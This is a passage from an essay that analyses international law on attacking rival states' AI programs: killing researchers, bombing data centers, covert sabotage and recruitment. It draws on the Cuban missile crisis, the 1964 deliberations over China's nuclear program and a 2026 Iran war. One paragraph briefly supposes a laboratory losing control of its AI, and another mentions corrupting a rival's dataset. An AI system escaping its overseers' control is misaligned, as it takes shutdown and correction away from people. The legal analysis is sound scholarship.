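One of Schmitt's questions, how advanced the weapons program was, points to a weakness in Israel's case. American intelligence agencies had said three months earlier that Iran was not building a bomb. If they were right, the scientists' work could not harm Israel until Iran's leaders decided to build one and then to use it or threaten to use it.

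### An employee, a contractor and an officer

In the case of the killed scientist, the target could be an employee of a private AI company, a researcher working under a defense contract, or an army officer who runs a military AI unit.

| Target | In peacetime | In an armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Company employee | Unlawful | Unlawful, unless the employee helps to carry out military operations |
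| Defense researcher | Unlawful | Unlawful on the ICRC's view; possibly lawful on Schmitt's |
| Army officer | Unlawful | Generally lawful at any time |

**The company employee** remains a civilian even if their model is the best in the world and the army later buys it. Schmitt's approach would not help the attacker much, because he requires the research to be intended for a weapon, and research on a commercial model is not. An employee's importance to the national economy is irrelevant. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* explains that even political leaders do not lose their protection by setting national strategy or approving military budgets. A chief executive who approves a training run is further from the fighting than they are.

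The employee's legal position changes if the company sends them to a military headquarters to adjust a targeting system for a particular raid. The ICRC counts people who analyze tactical intelligence for an attacking force as direct participants, and this work is very similar. Fixing a general software fault at the office would probably be ordinary maintenance.

**The defense researcher** is the hardest case in wartime. Neither side of the debate would consider a contract to improve military logistics enough to make a researcher a lawful target. The case for targeting would be strongest if one researcher alone knew how to finish a system that could disable the enemy's defenses within days. That is rare in AI, where large teams share code and test results and a colleague can often take over. If a state killed a researcher for being irreplaceable and the work continued, that would suggest its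 legal argument had been wrong from the start.

Military officers are lawful targets in war even when they are writing code at a desk. The rule is harder to apply to reservists, who are generally civilians until the army calls them up. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including some from Meta and OpenAI, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. Before attacking one of these executives, an enemy would have to know whether that person was on duty.

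In peacetime, the officer's rank gives an assassin no right to kill. It may even strengthen the victim state's legal case for responding with force, because an attack on its armed forces looks more like an armed attack than the murder of a company employee does. The assassin's government could argue that the killing itself started an armed conflict, so wartime rules applied to it. Zwanenburg thinks humanitarian law governs the opening attack of a war. But Callamard wrote, in a report on the American killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020 (excerpted by The Iran Primer), that a targeted killing must also satisfy the UN Charter and human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee also holds that a state that kills people through an act of aggression violates their right to life. Starting a war therefore does not make an otherwise unlawful assassination lawful.

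The legal analysis changes little when the target works on AI. A rival's approaching dominance is not an imminent threat to anyone's life, so killing its chief scientist in peacetime would be an arbitrary deprivation of life. If the scientist's laboratory is about to lose control of its AI, people may be in imminent danger, but killing the scientist would not stop the chips from running, and it might also eliminate the person who best understood how to shut the system down. Killing might conceivably be lawful if someone is about to release a lethal system on purpose and cannot be stopped in any other way, though even then the host country's police should act first if they can.

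### Hiring people away

A government can lawfully weaken a rival's program by offering its staff better jobs. It can give AI researchers fast visas, permanent residence for their families and access to more chips than they have at home. In the 2000s the CIA reportedly ran a program to persuade Iranian nuclear scientists to defect. A defection deprives a program of as much expertise as a killing would, and the scientist may also reveal what the laboratory was doing.

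Researchers, like everyone else, have the right to leave any country under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, though a government may restrict travel when necessary for national security. China has reportedly advised leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. A recruiter may not respond to such restrictions by threatening researchers or smuggling them out against their will, and a recruit who brings a stolen model along may be committing a crime in their home country.

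States can also stop their own people from helping a rival's program. In October 2022 the United States barred American citizens and residents from supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China without a license, and some quickly left their jobs at Chinese firms. Refusing visas to a rival's students, a form of retorsion, can limit the rival's supply of trained engineers in later years. But it also hurts the refusing state's own recruitment, because students who are kept out cannot stay to work there and may join the rival's program instead.

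## Whether the law restrains great powers

Government lawyers could tell an American president that bombing a Chinese data center would be illegal, and the president could order the strike anyway. The United States would veto any response by the Security Council, and China could not take the case to the International Court of Justice without American consent. China would have the same protection if it attacked an American program. Skeptics conclude that the law restrains only weak states.

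### The limits of prosecution

Leaders who start an illegal war can in theory go to prison. After the Second World War, tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo convicted German and Japanese leaders of "crimes against peace", now called the crime of aggression. No international court has tried anyone for it since, according to *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026). The crime covers only operations comparable to a war, and only people with the power to direct their country's forces can commit it. A long bombing campaign against a rival's AI program could qualify, but a single missile strike might not, and corrupting a dataset would not.

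The International Criminal Court in The Hague has been able to try the crime of aggression since 2018, but its rules exclude aggression committed by nationals of countries that have not joined the court, or on those countries' territory. The United States, China, Russia, Israel and Iran have not joined. The Security Council can still refer such a case to the court, unless a permanent member vetoes the referral. D'Alessandra attributes the narrow rules partly to the US government's longstanding fear of exposing American officials to prosecution. That fear suggests American governments gave the threat of prosecution some weight, though they mostly succeeded in removing it.

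German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in 2026 that classifying the Iran war under international law would have little effect. In the same statement, quoted by Just Security, he said that decades of European condemnation and sanctions had achieved little against Iran, partly because Europe would not back its interests with force. Belgium's defense minister, Theo Francken, said he supported international law but that it did not work in practice.

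Merz and Francken discussed whether law can stop a government that has decided to break it. Law might also affect that decision. A government's lawyers may narrow its options, its allies may refuse to help, and its courts or legislature may intervene. The government may also fear damage to its reputation or a precedent that a rival could use against it.

### Lawyers, legislatures and reputation

Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 shows both the influence of government lawyers and its limits. The attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, advised on March 7 that the safest legal course was to get a new Security Council resolution. The head of the armed forces, Michael Boyce, insisted on a clear assurance that the invasion was lawful before sending in troops. Goldsmith gave that assurance within days, although the Council had passed no new resolution.

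Lawyers have less influence if leaders consult them only after making a decision. The former American official who criticized the 2026 Iran letter in Just Security argues that lawyers must raise legal limits while a president still has choices. Leaders can also choose more accommodating lawyers. In February 2025 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the top military lawyers of the Army and Air Force and said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks.

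Courts have rarely stopped a war. In 2003 protesters broke into RAF Fairford, an English air base that American bombers were about to use against Iraq, and later argued that they were trying to prevent a crime of aggression. Britain's highest court held in 2006 that aggression was a crime under international law but not under English law. American courts usually leave disputes about war to the president and Congress. By the end of March 2026, both houses of Congress had voted on resolutions to curb the Iran war and narrowly defeated all of them, according to D'Alessandra. The debate in Washington was mostly about the American Constitution rather than the UN Charter.

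In March 2003, Turkey's parliament declined to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, so the United States invaded from the south instead. Turkey's president had said that the operation needed UN backing, but most Turks opposed the war anyway.

The damage to an attacker's reputation depends heavily on who the attacker is. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, 141 states condemned the invasion in the UN General Assembly, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. These measures were easier to defend because the invasion was illegal, but Russia kept fighting. The United States faced nothing comparable after invading Iraq in 2003 or attacking Iran in 2026. A state that bombed a foreign AI program could expect sanctions mainly from governments that already opposed it.

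### The Cuban quarantine of 1962

The Cuban missile crisis gives better evidence because officials recorded their arguments at the time. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether to bomb the sites or impose a naval blockade. *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), reproduced by Teaching American History, is State Department lawyer Leonard Meeker's account of their discussion on October 19.

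Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, thought self-defense could justify American action. Meeker pointed out that nobody had committed an armed attack, that a blockade was itself a use of force, and that the Security Council would not authorize it. He suggested asking the Organization of American States to approve the blockade under the Rio Treaty, a regional defense pact. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought self-defense was enough and rejected any requirement for regional approval. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, worried that the vote might fail and leave the president in an impossible position.

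The president chose the blockade and called it a "quarantine", since a blockade traditionally implied a state of war. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) record that Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the council on October 22 that the Rio Treaty was the best legal basis. The Organization of American States approved the measure the next day with no votes against, and the navy began enforcing it on October 24.

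The legal case for the quarantine had a serious weakness. Article 53 of the Charter requires the Security Council to approve regional enforcement action, and the Council had not done so. Meeker thought the United States could make a "reasonably good argument" that the quarantine was not enforcement action. He added that the United States could in any case prevent the Council from voting against the quarantine.

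Law clearly affected how the United States carried out the blockade. It explains why Washington sought votes in the Organization of American States (OAS), and partly explains why it called the blockade a "quarantine". *Memorandum from McCone to USIB members*, a planning memo by the CIA director, ruled out consulting allies or Latin American governments beforehand unless the OAS had to be convened for legal reasons. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, argued that the Soviets cared about legality and that the United States should have a strong legal case to show them.

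There is much less evidence that law ruled out the air strike. Rusk wanted a first step that would let both sides pause before one action led to another and then to nuclear war. On October 20 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cited an intelligence estimate that the Soviets would not use force to get their ships through a blockade, according to minutes from the JFK Library (1962). Robert Kennedy's main objection to bombing was moral. He compared it to Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor and said thousands of Cubans, and many Russians, would die without warning. When Meeker said the blockade's legality depended on regional approval, Robert Kennedy replied, "That's all political; it's not legal."

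The fear of setting a precedent influenced how the government's lawyers justified the quarantine of Cuba. Abram Chayes, then the State Department's legal adviser, later explained that the United States did not rely on Article 51 because, if a threatening deployment of missiles counted as an armed attack, each state could decide for itself when to use force. Moscow could have made the same argument about the American missiles in Turkey, near the Soviet border.

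Some of Kennedy's generals also believed that their chance to act was disappearing. General Maxwell Taylor said on October 19 that an air strike would be feasible for only a few more days, before the missiles became operational, so it was "now or never". By October 27 the CIA considered the medium-range missile sites operational. The next day the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove the American missiles from Turkey. The chance for a safe air strike may have passed, but other ways of removing the missiles remained. A government whose generals say it has only days to attack a nearly finished AI model should remember that it may still have other options after those days have passed.

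### The decision not to bomb China's nuclear program

In 1963 and 1964 the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program before it produced a bomb. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite this as a precedent for attacks on AI programs, but the United States decided not to attack.

President Kennedy was more interested in attacking China's nuclear facilities than his successor, Lyndon Johnson, was. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) quotes an interview in which the head of Kennedy's arms control agency recalled him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could take out the facilities. In December 1963, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that bombing was feasible but recommended considering nuclear weapons for the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

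The most detailed surviving analysis of whether to attack China's nuclear program is *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (Johnson 1964), written in April 1964 by Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not be dangerous enough to justify serious political harm or military risk. An attack would delay the program by four or five years at most, and might miss facilities that American intelligence had not found. China might retaliate against Taiwan. For a more lasting effect, the United States would have to destroy research laboratories, which could not be identified from photographs, and probably kill scientists too. That would be even harder to justify politically. The same problem applies to AI, since bombing a data center leaves the researchers alive and may miss copies of their work.

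In the paper, Johnson treated international law mainly as part of the problem of justifying an attack to others. He dismissed a "power play" as too politically damaging and looked for a justification in disarmament agreements. He thought that even if other states agreed to economic sanctions against countries that built nuclear weapons, a wide "logical legal and political gap" would remain between that agreement and an American attack on China, which would not have joined it. Such an agreement might even imply that military force was not allowed. Advocates of the MIRI treaty face the same problem with countries that refuse to join.

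On September 15, 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China test a bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". The president agreed. They were still willing to consider joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest when the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject ten days later. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

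Burr and Richelson attribute the decision not to attack to the Soviet refusal, Johnson's wish to avoid war with China, and the approaching presidential election. These records contain no evidence that the Charter decided the matter, although the word "unprovoked" resembles a legal argument. Law did contribute to the need for an acceptable public justification, which made an open attack less attractive. If the threat had seemed much worse or the Soviets had agreed to help, law probably would not have stopped the bombing.

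Robert Johnson called covert sabotage the "politically most feasible" form of action, and described a possible raid by a hundred Taiwanese commandos dropped from the air. China might not admit that such an attack had succeeded. But he expected few of the commandos to survive, and doubted that they could destroy a whole plant. When a senior CIA official raised the possibility of action against China's facilities in September, White House staff told him to keep quiet.

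American intelligence also misjudged China's first bomb. The CIA expected it to use plutonium, but it used uranium. In August the CIA predicted no test before the end of the year, but China tested the bomb less than two months later. Burr and Richelson think that an attack would have done far more harm than good, and that the analysts who expected a nuclear China to behave cautiously were right.

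### Bases and airspace during the 2026 Iran war

Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, a state that helps another attack illegally can be responsible for its part, but only if it knows the circumstances that make the attack wrongful. The UN's 1974 definition of aggression also covers a state that lets another use its territory for aggression against a third. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) explains that allowing the use of a base may not amount to aggression by the host, but that Britain would still have risked sharing responsibility for the first attacks on Iran by doing so.

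Spain refused to let the United States use the shared bases at Rota and Morón for the war. Its foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, said Spain would not allow any use outside its agreement with the United States or the UN Charter, according to Chatham House's *Sánchez’s principled stand against Trump matters. So does Merz’s silence* (2026). On March 3 President Trump threatened to end all trade with Spain, Fortune (2026) reported. He also said American forces could "just fly in and use" the bases but did not need to. At the end of the month, Spain closed its airspace to American aircraft taking part in the war, El Día's *España cierra su espacio aéreo a aviones de EE.UU* (2026) reported.

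Spain had reasons besides law to oppose the war. Its government had already refused in 2024 to let ships carrying weapons to Israel dock, and opposing the war was popular with many of its voters. But it consistently gave law as its reason and accepted a serious economic risk. In June, Defense Minister Margarita Robles told the United States that Spain would never support military action without the backing of international law, according to ABC Color's *Robles responde a EE.UU. que España nunca apoyará guerra sin aval* (2026). Military cooperation continued despite the dispute. *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) reported that the United States was expanding Morón's capacity for B-52 bombers in August.

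The United States needs Britain's permission to use British bases for its operations. Britain initially refused, but its position changed within days. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* cites British media reports that the attorney general, Richard Hermer, had warned of complicity in an illegal act. In *Iran* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, Hermer declined to say whether he had given any advice. But British ministers have a formal duty to comply with international law, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer said in the UK Government's *PM statement on Iran* (2026) that "we all remember the mistakes of Iraq". The 2003 Iraq war, which many Britons regard as illegal, was still affecting British decisions in 2026.

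By March 1 Iran had attacked several Gulf states that had not joined the war. Starmer then let American aircraft use RAF Fairford and Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean, to hit Iranian missile sites. The UK Government (2026) described this as collective self-defense of allies that had asked for help, and limited the strikes to sites involved in attacks on those allies. On March 20 the government extended the permission to missile sites that threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate*.

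The danger to British citizens and bases, and pressure from Trump, help explain why Britain changed its mind, but not the limits it set. Under the original permission, American pilots flying from Fairford could attack a launcher that had fired at Kuwait but not one that threatened only American troops. This rule has no military logic and makes sense only as an attempt to help without joining an illegal war. Chatham House doubts that pilots could apply the distinction in practice, since the same Iranian launchers may have fired at both.

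The refusals made the war less convenient but did not stop it. RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026) quotes the airpower researcher Christoph Bergs, who expected Britain's limits to keep the number of flights from its bases modest. Other hosts cooperated more, including Germany, which Trump thanked for access to its bases. An ally's refusal matters most when an attacker has no other good route to the target.

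Allies can also withhold intelligence. In November 2025 news organizations reported that Britain had stopped sharing some information about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it considered the American strikes on them illegal, but the strikes continued.

### Is the ban on force dying?

The Iran war can support the view that the UN Charter's rules on force no longer matter. The United States and Israel attacked without a convincing legal case, many Western governments supported them or avoided the question of legality, and nobody could make them stop. Cohen and Shany consider this view in Just Security, and think it would mean a return to the Cold War idea that law merely reflects power. If governments openly stop judging their friends' wars by the Charter, their objections to other countries' wars will seem political rather than legal.

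Cohen and Shany find the opposite reading more persuasive, at least in part, because they think many governments bent the rules in Iran's case without rejecting them altogether. On the day the war began, another article in Just Security said that the United States no longer seemed interested in paying "even lip service" to international law, but ten days later it sent the Security Council its self-defense letter.

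A letter to the Security Council shows that a government still feels it must justify itself under the law, but it is weak evidence that the law affected the government's decision. The United States could have sent much the same letter whatever it had learned about Iran's plans. Spain and Britain offer better evidence that the rule survives, because each limited its help to a powerful ally and risked retaliation for doing so. The ban on force therefore restrains the states an attacker asks for help more than it restrains the United States. The ban would be closer to disappearing if governments openly claimed a right to attack any rival whose future power they fear, and other governments accepted the claim.

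### What this means for the United States and China

In 1964 the United States decided not to attack China, which did not yet have nuclear weapons. China now has hundreds of warheads, and could respond to an attack on its data centers by bombing American data centers or American bases in Asia. Fear of that response would restrain an American president even if the government's lawyers approved the strike. Fear of American retaliation likewise protects American data centers from China. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every open attack, however. India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other's territory in May 2025, and neither used its nuclear weapons.

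Law may have more influence on covert sabotage, because fear of retaliation is weaker. A government that could corrupt a rival's data without starting a war would still have to consider whether its own lawyers would approve, and whether it wanted the rival to do the same. The United States has so many data centers that it would have much to lose if states came to treat such sabotage as normal. But secrecy weakens most of the ways law works. Allies cannot refuse to help with an operation they know nothing about, and an unidentified attacker's reputation does not suffer. American law requires the president to approve covert actions and inform Congress's intelligence committees. It forbids covert actions that violate the Constitution or American statutes, but does not mention international law.

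Law can also matter because sabotage often involves computers in countries other than the target. When the United States attacked Islamic State's online propaganda in 2016, American officials argued about whether to notify the countries that hosted the group's material, some of which were allies. They notified some of the host countries. An American agency that wanted to reach a Chinese laboratory through servers in Germany would face the same question, and Germany might object to the intrusion even if it shared American fears about Chinese AI.

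Countries that host other states' data centers have the most to gain from the law, because most of them have no nuclear weapons. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could not deter a great power alone, so its safety would depend partly on whether other states respected its right to self-defense and came to its aid. It would also have a strong reason to refuse any use of its territory that could make it a party to another state's attack. Iran treated American bases across the region as targets in 2026. In June, Iran's deputy foreign minister called attacks launched from Italy and Romania an act of aggression, according to Europa Press' *Irán se hace eco de declaraciones de Rutte sobre ataques lanzados* (2026).

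For an open attack on China, the United States would probably want to use bases in Japan, South Korea or the Philippines. Under a 1960 agreement, it must consult Japan before launching combat operations from Japanese bases, except to defend Japan against an armed attack. Japan's government could say that a Chinese training run is not an armed attack and refuse. Japan would also have a military reason to refuse, because Chinese missiles can reach those bases, but the legal reason would let it refuse without breaking with the United States or admitting that it was afraid of China.
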